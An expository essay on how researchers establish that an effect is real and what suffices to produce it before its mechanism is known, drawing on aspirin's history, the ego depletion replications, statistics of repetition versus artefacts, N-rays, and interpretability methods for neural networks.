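# Establishing that an effect is real and sufficient before its mechanism is known

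## The three questions: is it there, what is enough to produce it, how does it work

Researchers often establish that an effect exists long before anyone can explain how it works. An effect is a repeatable difference in an outcome between two conditions that differ in a stated factor, such as less pain with a drug than without it, or redder skin after an hour of ultraviolet light than after an hour in the shade. Such a finding can lead to three separate claims: that the effect is there, that a named factor is enough to produce it, and that a particular mechanism connects the factor to the effect. These claims need different evidence, but people easily confuse them because one sentence can contain all three. Someone who says "The drug relieves pain by blocking an enzyme" is claiming that pain decreases, that the drug causes the decrease, and that it does so by blocking the enzyme.

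### Aspirin before and after 1971

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made acetylsalicylic acid in 1897, and the company named it Aspirin. It became one of the most widely used medicines in the world, but for some seventy years the people who took and prescribed it had no good account of how it worked. The pharmacologist John Vane proposed one in *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* (1971). Aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase, an enzyme that starts the production of prostaglandins, which are signalling molecules that widen blood vessels and make nerves more sensitive to pain.

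We can show that aspirin relieves pain by comparing people who take it with similar people who do not. To show that acetylsalicylic acid is enough to produce the relief, we have to separate it from whatever else comes with a tablet, such as the reassurance of having taken something. Neither comparison involves cyclooxygenase, the enzyme that aspirin inhibits according to Vane's prostaglandin theory, so both results would stand even if Vane were wrong about the enzyme. M. J. H. Smith thought for some years that he was. In *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs*, Vane (1978) responded to Smith's continued defence of an alternative view by calling the prostaglandin theory "monumentally secure and accepted".

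Identifying the enzyme did not fully explain the mechanism either. Ferreira, Moncada and Vane (1997), in *Prostaglandins and the mechanism of analgesia produced by aspirin-like drugs*, recall that two years after the proposal the part prostaglandins play in pain was still unclear. Prostaglandins caused no pain when applied to the base of a blister but did when injected. The question of what is enough to produce an effect therefore arose again within the mechanism, because whether a prostaglandin was enough to cause pain depended on where the experimenters put it. For the same reason, a claim that some factor is sufficient means little unless the background conditions are stated.

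### Data, phenomena and theory

In 1950 doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain, but not how. A common picture of science includes only observations and the theories that predict and explain them, so it has no good place for this kind of knowledge. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, add a layer between the two. Data are the particular records of an experiment, such as thermometer readings, photographs of particle tracks or the reaction times of volunteers. A phenomenon is the stable feature of the world that the records are evidence for. Bogen and Woodward argue that theories explain phenomena and hardly ever explain data.

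Bogen and Woodward's main example is the melting point of lead. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had cited "lead melts at 327 degrees C" as a law about things people can observe, but they reply that nobody observes the melting point itself. Even with good equipment, repeated measurements of the same sample give slightly different readings. Each reading is the true melting point plus the sum of many small errors. If those errors are independent, roughly equal in size and as likely to be positive as negative, the readings will be roughly normally distributed, and their mean will be a good estimate of the true value. The standard error of that mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the readings and n is their number. Twenty-five readings with a mean of 327.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C give a standard error of 0.1 °C, so the experimenter can report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C even if no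 single reading was 327.5 °C.

This procedure makes no use of the crystal structure of lead. One can infer a phenomenon from data without a theory that explains it because the inference relies on assumptions about the errors, which a theory of why lead melts where it does would not help to establish. A later theory may explain why the melting point is near 327 degrees, but it cannot explain why a particular reading came out a little high, because that also depended on the purity of the sample, the gap between sample and sensor, and how quickly the observer noticed the lead begin to melt.

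Woodward (1989), in *Data and Phenomena*, argues that researchers can usually judge whether data are reliable evidence without tracing how each record came about. They ask whether the result recurs, whether they have controlled other factors that could produce the same records, and whether the statistics are sound. In the 1920s, for example, Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and a group in Vienna disagreed over whether elements such as carbon give off protons under bombardment by alpha particles. Both groups counted faint flashes on a screen through a microscope. The Cambridge group tested the people doing the counting and found that even trained observers could not reliably tell a proton's flash from an alpha particle's. This finding did a great deal to resolve the dispute, and it required no new theory of the nucleus.

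A phenomenon should also be detectable in more than one way. In 1973 physicists at CERN, near Geneva, took about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks and judged that roughly 100 of them showed weak neutral currents, a type of interaction in which particles exchange no electric charge. A team at the National Accelerator Laboratory in the United States used electronic detectors, and in its crucial run counted 8 records out of about 330 as evidence. A theory had already predicted neutral currents, so the effect was not found before it had an explanation. But the two sets of records had almost nothing in common except what they were evidence for, so a quirk of either apparatus is unlikely to account for both. Woodward adds that a real phenomenon should become easier to detect as instruments improve. The alleged effects of parapsychology become harder to detect, which is a good reason to doubt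 them.

*Making contact with observations* objects to the distinction on the grounds that no theory is compared with evidence on its own. With suitable auxiliary hypotheses, about the thermometer for example, a theory does entail data and may even explain them. One of the paper's cases is the melting point of lead. The paper may well be right about what a theory can do with auxiliary hypotheses, but people can still infer the melting point from the readings without any theory of melting. That inference is weakest in its assumptions about error. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the estimated melting point will be wrong even though the standard error is small.

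Philosophers also disagree about what a phenomenon is. Apel (2011) rejects the common reading that phenomena are simply patterns in data sets. Baetu, in *Mechanisms in Molecular Biology*, comes closer to that reading and defines phenomena as the data that recur when researchers replicate an experiment. Laboratories can apply this definition directly, but taken literally it would seem to count a faulty thermometer's error as a phenomenon, because the error recurs every time. An artefact is a result produced by the instrument, procedure or analysis rather than by the factor under study. Some artefacts replicate reliably, and calling them artefacts requires Bogen and Woodward's account, in which phenomena exist in the world and the data can mislead researchers about them.

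### What counts as knowing the mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as enzymes or receptors, and activities are what they do, such as binding or blocking. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the arrows are the activities. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap there. They also argue that we must know what something does before we can know its capacities. For example, we don't know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve a headache unless we know that it produces relief.

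A description with such gaps is a mechanism sketch. It has black boxes in place of the missing steps, so researchers can see what remains to be found. On the evidence of the early 1970s, Vane's proposal was a sketch of how aspirin relieves pain: aspirin → less prostaglandin → less pain. There was good chemical evidence for the first step, but the second was unclear. Later descriptions include more of the steps by which the body makes prostaglandins. Baetu describes how, in a type of white blood cell, harmful stimuli free a protein called NF-κB, which moves to the cell nucleus and switches on genes, including the gene for a form of cyclooxygenase. The resulting prostaglandins cause redness, swelling and pain, but Baetu points out that this account does not specify how.

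Machamer and colleagues say that a field's explanations of mechanisms "bottom out" in parts and activities that the field takes as unproblematic, and that this stopping point differs between fields and changes over time. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely go down to quantum physics. Whether the mechanism of an effect is known therefore depends on the level at which someone wants to explain it.

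An account of how something works can also have no gaps and still be wrong. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It was right about several things and showed the energy source and the place where the work happens, but it had no step that puts the amino acids, the building blocks, in the right order. James Watson's 1954 version added one. He adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and supposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it, and that neighbours then bond. Every stage is easy to picture, but the main idea was wrong. The DNA of different species varies widely, while the RNA in their ribosomes, where proteins form, turned out to be very similar, so the holes could hardly be responsible for such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon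 intelligible without being correct, which is a reason to be wary of accepting an effect because its proposed mechanism is easy to understand.

Knowing that some mechanism exists is also different from knowing which one it is. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) observe in *An Introduction to Mechanisms* that a clinical study, which measures a treatment and an outcome together, gives indirect evidence that a mechanism links the two but normally does not show how it works. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much of the mechanism one must know before calling the treatment a cause.

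### Three senses of "sufficient"

The word "sufficient" causes trouble of its own, since writers on these subjects use it for three different things.

"Sufficient" can mean enough to produce the effect at all. Baetu uses it this way in describing the last stage of finding a mechanism, when researchers put the proposed parts back together, in a test tube, in a computer simulation or on paper, to show that the parts can produce the phenomenon and, ideally, are "sufficient to produce" it. Whether something is sufficient always depends on background conditions. The HIV drug abacavir sets off a dangerous allergic reaction in about 5% of the people who take it. In 2002, researchers found that the reaction occurs only in people who carry a gene variant called HLA-B*5701, so abacavir is not sufficient to cause it in patients without the variant.

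"Sufficient" can also mean enough to account for the effect's full size. Parkkinen and colleagues apply this stricter standard when they say that a mechanism must explain the magnitude of a correlation as well as its existence. A mechanism that operates in only a few patients cannot explain a large average benefit across a whole trial. Suppose that a drug lowers pain scores by 30 points, and that blocking one enzyme by some other means lowers them by 12. Blocking the enzyme is then enough to produce pain relief, but it accounts for only 40% of the drug's effect, leaving 18 points unexplained.

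In the remaining sense, "sufficient" describes evidence that is good enough to act on. Parkkinen and colleagues use it this way when they write that studies of mechanisms "are not normally sufficient on their own" to justify a treatment. How much evidence a doctor or regulator needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence can be good enough to act on even when the factor produces only part of an effect, and a factor can be enough to produce an effect that nobody has yet studied properly. From here on, "sufficient" is used in one of the two causal senses, enough to produce the effect or enough to account for its size, unless the text says otherwise.

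### Neural networks as a place to ask

The same questions come up in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new list on. In symbols, h′ = f(Wh + b), where h is the incoming list, W holds the weights, b is a list of constants and f is the simple function. An automatic training procedure sets the weights through many small adjustments until the network does its task well, and after that they normally stay fixed. The lists of numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every input. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and large ones have many billions of weights. Because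 no programmer chose the weights one by one, a model's makers can find that it reliably does something they cannot explain.

Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read information from a model's activations. To test whether a layer encodes past tense, they might run a thousand sentences through the model, save the activations h at that layer, and fit a list of numbers w and a constant c so that w·h + c is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the others. They then try the probe on sentences not used in the fitting. If it does well, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. This does not show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

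A researcher who has a network's weights and the means to run it can record every internal value, change any one of them, and run the same input again with everything else held fixed. Few experimenters in other fields have this much control. Biologists showed that a protein called IκB helps to switch off the inflammatory response described above by comparing normal cells with cells in which the protein's gene carried mutations, but no two cells are quite alike. An interpretability researcher can compare the same network with and without a change. The main practical limit is that many companies do not release the weights of the models they sell.

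Tracing the causes of each reading from the lead sample was hopeless, but researchers can trace every calculation in a network. Even that complete record does not explain the mechanism. It accounts exactly for how the model produced one answer to one question, but it barely helps explain why the model answers questions of that sort as it does. To explain that, researchers need to describe larger parts of the network and what they do, and they have not yet agreed whether those parts are single units, directions that run across many units, or whole groups of layers.

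## Whether to start with the effect or with an explanation

Researchers can choose whether to show first that an effect exists or how it works. Psychologists have argued about this choice a great deal in recent years, because other laboratories repeated many well-known experiments and did not find the effects that whole theories had grown up to explain. The argument for starting with the effect is short:

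1. Explaining something that does not occur is wasted work.
2. Researchers can establish that an effect occurs without testing theories that explain it.
3. So they should establish the effect first and explain it afterwards.

Checking whether an effect is real before trying to explain it can save time. Suppose a team needs C months to establish whether an effect is real and E months to explain it, and the effect has a probability p of being real. Explaining first takes E + C months whatever the result. Checking first takes C + pE months on average, because the team explains the effect only if it is real. Checking first therefore saves (1 − p)E months on average, which is a year if the effect has an even chance of being real and the explanation takes two years. But this calculation assumes that C is the same in both cases, and much of the dispute is about that assumption. A team that already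 has an explanation may establish the effect faster because it knows where to look and what to control, which would reduce or eliminate the saving.

### The case for establishing effects first

In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) complain that psychological theories come and go without anyone decisively refuting or accepting them; one book lists 83 theories of behaviour change alone. Eronen and Bringmann blame this partly on a shortage of robust phenomena, ones that researchers can detect in several independent ways. A theory has to fit every relevant phenomenon, so each well-established phenomenon rules some theories out. Darwin's theory had to fit the distribution of similar bird species across the Galapagos islands, the fossil record, and what breeders had achieved with pigeons, cattle and dogs. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model lasted partly because it was so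 hard to find another that fitted centuries of records of the planets' movements equally well.

They add that a phenomenon can be worth knowing about even without a theory to explain it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a robust finding, but psychologists' explanations of such biases remain controversial. A judge or a doctor can guard against the bias whichever explanation turns out to be right.

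Lavelle (2025), in *Less Theory, More Observation*, wants psychologists to start earlier, with what she calls theory-lite observation: describing what people do, mostly in everyday settings, without aiming to support a particular theory. Her best example comes from head cameras worn by infants. Fausey and colleagues found that faces dominate a very young infant's view and that hands replace them as the child becomes more mobile. In another study, a parent and a toddler both wore cameras and sat across a low table with three toys on it. The parent's camera showed all three toys, each small and steady, while the toddler's often showed one toy close up, hiding the others. The researchers then guessed that toddlers learn an object's name best while that object fills their view, and two of them later tested the idea in an experiment. Lavelle insists on this last step because the recordings in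 which someone first noticed a pattern cannot also confirm it.

Nak and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Psychological Phenomena*, argue that much psychological research should count as establishing phenomena rather than testing theories. They divide this work into two stages, which the psychologist Rubin describes in a 2026 essay criticising the approach. Researchers first detect a phenomenon, then consolidate it by checking that it is reliable, that the measurements are valid and that it generalises. For example, a team that notices that volunteers prefer faces they have seen before has detected a phenomenon. The team consolidates the finding by repeating the test with different faces, other measures of preference and volunteers in other countries. In a passage that Rubin quotes, Nak and colleagues write that trying to explain something before knowing whether it occurs "seems to be a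 futile exercise".

These writers disagree mostly about whether establishing phenomena should replace theorising or accompany it. *PsychoFacts* (2025), a conference abstract for a database of psychological phenomena, recommends that empirical work establish phenomena "instead of testing and constructing theories". Lavelle says that theorising and observation should go on together, and objects only to formal theories proposed before anyone has agreed on what they should explain. Eronen and Bringmann also deny that theorising is a waste of resources.

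### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the supposed effect in which people do worse at a task that needs self-control, such as a difficult puzzle, after an earlier task that also needed it, such as resisting a plate of cookies. Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who introduced it in 1998, explained it with what became known as the strength model, in which self-control draws on a single limited resource, so using it for one purpose leaves less for others. In 2007 a team that included Baumeister proposed that the resource was glucose. They reported that acts of self-control lowered blood glucose, and that a sugary drink restored performance while an artificially sweetened one did not. In 2012 Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed instead that people who have exerted themselves lose motivation and shift their attention, and that no general resource runs out. By then hundreds of studies that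 seemed to support the strength model had appeared or were on the way.

In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published the first large test of the effect itself, a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people under a plan registered in advance. Volunteers watched words on a screen. The control group pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter e, while the other group had to hold back if another vowel was close to the e. Everyone then did a second task that required ignoring distracting information.

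Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Hagger and other colleagues pooled the published studies in 2010 and got a d of about 0.6. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen member of the control group would beat a randomly chosen member of the depleted group about two times in three. The 2016 replication gave a d of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. At 0.04, the control group's member would do so about 51% of the time. Eronen and Bringmann report that most of the individual laboratories' confidence intervals included zero, and that Hagger's team concluded that if there is any effect, it is "close to zero".

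Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs replied that the letter task had not depleted anyone. In the older version, people first crossed out every e until it became a habit, then had to break the habit. The computer version left out the habit-forming step. Vohs then led a second project, published in 2021, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people, each laboratory using one of two procedures for depleting self-control. The planned analysis gave a d of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was a modest one of around 0.3. When the team included people whom the plan had excluded, d rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. A defender can therefore still argue that the effect exists, but it would be far smaller than the one the strength model was meant to explain.

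The reply about the letter task may well have been right, but it does little to defend the older research. Eronen and Bringmann describe a 2019 study by Wimmer and colleagues, who found no evidence that the letter-cancellation task, one of the most widely used ways of inducing ego depletion, affects self-control. If the task has no effect, then a replication that used such a task was a poor test of ego depletion, and so was every successful experiment that had used one.

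Establishing an effect before explaining it saves effort only if the standard for establishing it is high enough to reject effects that aren't real. The glucose research looks like a clear case of wasted work, since there is no missing resource to identify if the first task makes almost no difference to the second. But a rule to establish the effect first would probably not have prevented it, because in 2007 most psychologists in the field believed that dozens of positive studies had already established ego depletion.

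The case also partly supports starting with an explanation. Psychologists could not settle whether the letter task was a fair test because, as Lurquin and Miyake pointed out in 2017, nobody had clearly defined self-control. If someone had worked out early on what the strength model required of a depleting task, the two sides might have agreed in advance on what would count as a test. Some theoretical work would have made C smaller in the earlier calculation.

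*Reproducibility in Psychological Science* is more sceptical. It argues that nobody can completely verify or refute a psychological effect, because research never finds a cause that is both necessary and sufficient for what people do. For instance, using up self-control cannot be necessary for losing it later, since other things can also make people lose it. This standard is too strict, because a repeatable difference between two conditions is no less real when something else can produce the same outcome.

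### Whether explanations can wait

Rubin denies that researchers can establish an effect without testing explanations of it. One of his reasons is that a newly detected phenomenon is supposed to be surprising, and researchers can't know that it is until they check that no existing theory explains it. They do need that check to show that an effect is new, but it has little to do with whether the effect exists. Aspirin, for example, relieved pain just as much before Vane explained how it works as it did afterward.

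Rubin has a better case on artefacts. Volunteers in an experiment sometimes guess what the experimenter hopes to see and behave accordingly. Psychologists call the cues they use demand characteristics. A team that wants to show that its effect is real has to rule these out, and Rubin says that doing so tests and rejects one explanation, which shortens the list of possible causes. Similarly, if researchers looking for the limits of an effect find it in Western cultures and not elsewhere, they have a reason to reject any mechanism that culture would not influence.

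A defender of starting with the effect can answer that demand characteristics would explain the data but not the effect, because if they were responsible, the factor under study would have no effect. This answer is sound, although the distinction is less clear in psychology, where guessing what an experimenter wants is a mental process that a psychologist might study. A team can also reject this explanation without having another. Rubin has shown that establishing an effect tells us something about its cause, but not that researchers need a theory of the true cause before they begin.

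His strongest objection is that researchers use theory to decide where to look. For example, a team that suspects men have higher self-esteem than women only in situations where men also have higher social status would know which situations to compare. Without that suspicion, the team might average over all of them and miss the difference. Even Lavelle's example supports him, since the researchers who put cameras on toddlers already thought that toddlers' own movements might select what they see.

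But a theory can guide research only if it is definite, and many psychological theories are not. Lavelle describes experiments by Simone Schnall and colleagues, who reasoned that if emotions drive moral judgement, people who feel disgust will judge others more harshly. Lavelle points out that the theory fits the opposite prediction equally well, that disgust distracts people and makes wrongdoing bother them less. Testing an explanation can also take much longer than thinking of one. A conjecture about social status may take an afternoon, while the glucose studies took years. Rubin gives researchers a good reason to think about explanations while they look for an effect, but hardly a reason to spend years testing one before anybody has found the effect.

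Rubin also sets out the best reply his opponents have. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he distinguishes interpretative theories, which researchers need to make sense of a measurement, from explanatory theories, which account for the effect. Nak and colleagues accept that every method and concept a researcher uses involves interpretative theories. They only want to delay testing explanatory theories. This works well for the melting point of lead, where researchers need a theory of thermometers but no theory of melting.

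Starting with the effect works less well for self-control. Eronen and Bringmann say that to show that a psychological test is valid (that it measures what it is meant to measure), researchers must show that variation in the attribute causes the variation in the scores. Psychologists who want to validate a measure of self-control therefore need a causal theory of how self-control affects performance. The strength model is also such a theory, so the theory they need to interpret the measurement overlaps with the one they want to put off.

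How fully the reply answers Rubin therefore depends on how one describes the effect. Researchers can establish that people who followed the complicated letter rule did worse on the next task than people who followed the simple one before they explain anything, provided they know how to assign volunteers at random, record their scores and compare them. But the claim that using self-control leaves people with less of it already contains part of an explanation, so researchers can establish it only by doing some of the explaining. Eronen and Bringmann point out that resisting cookies might also change people's motivation or make them angry and frustrated. They call interventions of this kind fat-handed, since they change several variables when the experimenter wants to change one. Even a large and repeatable difference between the groups would leave open whether self-control was responsible.

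Rubin's last concern is how researchers respond to a failed replication. Naïve falsificationists, as Lakatos called them, treat the method as beyond question and count the failure against the theory. Rubin would let researchers instead propose a hidden moderator, meaning a difference between the original study and the replication that made the effect disappear, provided that they can test it independently. The danger is that a defender can always think of another difference. Zwaan and colleagues complained in 2018 that critics could use hidden moderators to question direct replication altogether. Baumeister and Vohs's complaint about the missing habit met Rubin's condition, because anyone could run the experiment with the habit put back. Since 2021, though, a defender who blames the procedure has had to find fault with more than one, and each fault makes the effect narrower than psychologists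 originally claimed.

### Whether effects add up to a theory

In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) doubt that establishing a large number of effects would bring psychologists much closer to understanding the mind, even if every one of them were real. They compare it to writing a novel by collecting sentences from randomly generated strings of letters. Most of the strings would be useless, and the useful ones may never turn up.

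Their alternative is to begin with capacities, such as the ability to learn a language, recognise a face or plan a journey. They use an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins to show how effects relate to capacities. Two machines can multiply. One works digit by digit, as children learn to do at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The second machine takes twice as long to calculate 24 × N as 12 × N, because it performs twice as many additions. The first takes about the same time for both, since 12 and 24 each have two digits. An experimenter who timed the second machine would discover a "linearity effect". The effect would be real, but studying it would not teach anyone what multiplication is. It is useful for finding out which of the two methods a machine uses, but only once someone has thought of both methods.

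van Rooij and Baggio therefore want psychologists to state first what a capacity does, as a function f that takes each possible input to an output. For multiplication this is f(a, b) = ab. They can then ask which procedures could compute that function, discard the implausible ones, and run experiments on effects for which the surviving candidates make different predictions. They call the work done before the experiments the theoretical cycle, and they expect it to give theories some plausibility before anyone tests them.

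Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, give a statistical reason to want theory early. In what they call discovery-oriented research, a theory only suggests where to look for effects, and failing to find one does not count against the theory. They argue that such searches carry a high risk of false positives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses of which one in ten is true, that their experiments detect 80% of real effects, and that 5% of the false hypotheses pass by chance. They will report 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries will be wrong. If a good theory had led them to hypotheses of which half were true, they would report 400 real effects and 25 false ones, and 6% would be wrong. This assumes a theory good enough to pick out true hypotheses, and psychologists disagree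 about how to get one.

Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, questions whether the two stages can be separated at all. Her example is working memory, which holds a few items for several seconds while we use them. George Miller put its capacity at seven items, give or take two, in 1956, and Nelson Cowan argued for four, give or take one, in 2000. The estimates could differ so much because people group items into chunks. Someone who knows the abbreviations will remember the letters B B C N A T O as two chunks, while someone who doesn't may have to remember seven. To measure the capacity, a researcher must decide what counts as one chunk, and some of Cowan's critics replied that his method assumed a particular understanding of chunking. In Feest's view, researchers are often still working out what they are studying, and they use effects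 such as chunking as evidence about it. They have to make tentative assumptions about working memory before they can measure its capacity, and may revise those assumptions afterwards.

This counts against the strict version of the effect-first rule, in which theorizing begins only once the collection of effects is complete. It counts less against the recommendations of Lavelle and of Eronen and Bringmann. Lavelle shares van Rooij and Baggio's low opinion of piling up laboratory effects, which is why she wants psychologists to go to nurseries and family homes. And van Rooij and Baggio agree that some facts are known before they are explained. People knew that apples fall from trees before Newton had a theory of gravity, and we know that humans can learn languages although nobody can fully explain how. The disagreement is over which facts are worth establishing. A theory can help researchers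 choose, but they still have to find out whether the effects it predicts occur.

### Studies of neural networks

The same question arises in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that looks for mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for this research and say a study may take up any of them "without following a fixed sequence". They draw many of their cases from neuroscience, where these problems arose first.

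Hu and colleagues start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see whether the second run then shows the first run's behaviour. The result can change with how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use to judge the output. Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to treat the choice of what to study, whether single units or large groups of them, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still read details of a task from neural activity after leaving out the individual neurons that responded selectively to those details, which a study of only the selective neurons would have missed.

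Probes can show that a component holds information without showing that the information is used, and the same problem arises in studying the brain. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those places predicts how the person will categorise the object. A component can also matter to a behaviour without performing it. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so it exaggerates what this one contributes. A similar recovery happens in language models, where later parts of the network can partly make up for a component that researchers have removed.

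Once researchers know what the components do, Hu and colleagues want them to find out how the components depend on one another. In mice, an area on each side of the brain becomes active before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. Hu and colleagues then want researchers to ask which parts of the explanation stay the same under other conditions, and to change what they study if the answer suggests a better choice. In some language models, a circuit's method stays fairly constant during training even though different components come to carry it out.

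Researchers have good reasons to move back and forth among these questions, since an answer to one can change how they understand another, but all of the questions are about mechanism. Hu and colleagues begin with a network and a behaviour of interest, and they ask researchers to specify what they want to explain precisely enough to tell what kind of explanation it needs. A team can hardly do that if it does not know whether the behaviour occurs reliably. So their advice does little to weaken the argument for establishing the effect first. This order suits neural networks well, because a researcher who has the model can often run it on a thousand new inputs in an afternoon, while working out the mechanism may take months. C is then very small compared with E, and a team saves almost nothing by skipping the check.

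## Showing that the effect is real: ruling out chance and artefacts

A quick check saves effort only if it would give a different result when there is no effect. Chance can make an effect appear where there is none, as when one group of volunteers happens to score better than another. So can an artefact, such as a faulty timer that adds a few milliseconds to everyone's time in one group. Researchers who repeat an experiment until they trust the result have dealt with chance, which rarely produces the same difference again and again, but they may have done almost nothing about artefacts, which can produce it every time.

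### The steps in order

Suppose a team wants to know whether caffeine makes people react faster. Volunteers take a tablet, wait half an hour, and press a key as soon as a light comes on.

The team first states what it will compare and what result would count as failure. It might compare a tablet containing 200 mg of caffeine with an identical-looking one containing none, and commit in advance to dropping the claim if caffeine shortens reaction times by less than 10 milliseconds. A team that skips this step can present nearly any result as a success, for instance by deciding afterwards that caffeine was supposed to make reaction times more consistent.

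The team then sets the number of volunteers. Most tests accept a false-positive rate of 5%, so when there is no real difference, one experiment in twenty will still show one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each of the two groups needs roughly n = 16/d² people, where d is the measure of effect size used in the ego depletion studies. If reaction times have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds and the team expects a gain of 20, then d is 20/40, or 0.5, and each group needs 64 people. For a gain of 10 milliseconds, each group needs 256, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

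The team also has to choose its analysis in advance, since there are usually several reasonable ones. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups given the same brain-imaging data and the same question had reached different results. Trying several analyses and keeping the most favourable one raises the false-positive rate well above 5%. Checking the data as they come in and stopping once the result is significant also raises it, to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks.

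Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If the team measures 20 unrelated things and caffeine affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. This makes real effects harder to detect, so researchers with thousands of outcomes often prefer a less strict method that limits the expected share of false positives among their findings.

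The remaining steps deal with artefacts. In a blind test, neither the volunteers nor the researchers running the session know who has taken caffeine. A researcher who knows may encourage one group a little more, or find a reason to discard its slowest results. Blinding can fail because caffeine makes some people jittery. A careful team therefore asks the volunteers at the end which tablet they think they took.

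The team also needs controls. A positive control is a case where the procedure should find a difference. The team could connect a device that presses the key 200 milliseconds after the light, reset it to 180, and check that the equipment detects the change. If it doesn't, a failure to find any effect of caffeine would mean very little. A negative control leaves out the factor under study, for example by comparing two groups who both took the inert tablet. A null system goes through the same procedure but lacks the effect. The key-pressing device, set to a constant delay, would be one. No tablet can affect it, so if it appears faster in the caffeine sessions, something is wrong with the timer or the analysis. For the same reason, researchers who ask a language model whether they have altered its activations must also ask when they have not, since a model that tends to answer yes would seem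 to notice every change.

Finally, the team, or preferably a different one, repeats the experiment with an instrument that does not share the first one's likely faults, such as a high-speed camera instead of the computer's clock.

### How much repetition is worth

Suppose an effect has a 1% chance of being real before anyone tests it, and the experiment has the usual 80% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are false, and 495 of those also test positive. So 80 of the 575 positive results are right, and one positive result raises the probability that the effect is real from 1% to only about 14%.

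Each further independent positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, which is 16. The odds start at 1 to 99, so three positive results raise them to 16³/99, or about 41 to 1. The probability that the effect is real therefore rises from 1% to about 98%.

But this assumes that only chance can produce a false positive. Now allow a 2% prior probability that there is no effect but there is an artefact, one that gives positive results 80% of the time. That leaves 97% for neither. After three positive results, the weights are:

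- effect: 0.01 × 0.8³ = 0.00512
- artefact: 0.02 × 0.8³ = 0.01024
- neither: 0.97 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00012

The effect now has about 33% of the total, and further repetition barely helps.

| Positive results in a row | Probability of the effect if only chance can mislead | Probability of the effect if an artefact is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 72% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 33% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 33% |

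The three positive results have almost ruled out chance, but they don't help distinguish a real effect from the artefact. Both make a positive result equally likely, so the artefact is still twice as probable as the effect, as it was at the start. Repetition can even favour the artefact. If the artefact gives positive results 95% of the time, it makes a run of them more likely than a real effect does, and after three the probability that the effect is real is about 23%.

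A different instrument can distinguish a real effect from an artefact. Suppose a second instrument also detects a real effect 80% of the time but is unaffected by the artefact, so it gives a positive result only 5% of the time when there is no real effect. One positive result from this instrument raises the probability that the effect is real from 33% to 89%, which no number of repetitions with the first instrument could have done. A negative result lowers it from 33% to about 9%.

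These numbers are invented, and researchers can seldom estimate the chance of an artefact they have not thought of. But 2% is hardly a pessimistic guess for a new and delicate apparatus.

### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the university. Physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity within the previous decade, so another kind did not seem far-fetched. Most observers looked for N-rays by watching a dimly glowing surface in a dark room and judging whether it grew brighter. About 120 scientists eventually claimed to have detected them, in some 300 papers. Several well-known physicists, including Lord Kelvin in Britain and Heinrich Rubens in Germany, tried and saw nothing.

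The American physicist Robert Wood also failed to detect N-rays, and in 1904 he went to Nancy to see the experiments himself. In one demonstration, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the N-rays into a spectrum, as a glass prism does with light. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. According to the American Physical Society's article *September 1904*, Blondlot still insisted that he saw the same pattern. Wood also swapped a metal file, which was supposed to give off N-rays, for a piece of wood, and the observers still reported the rays.

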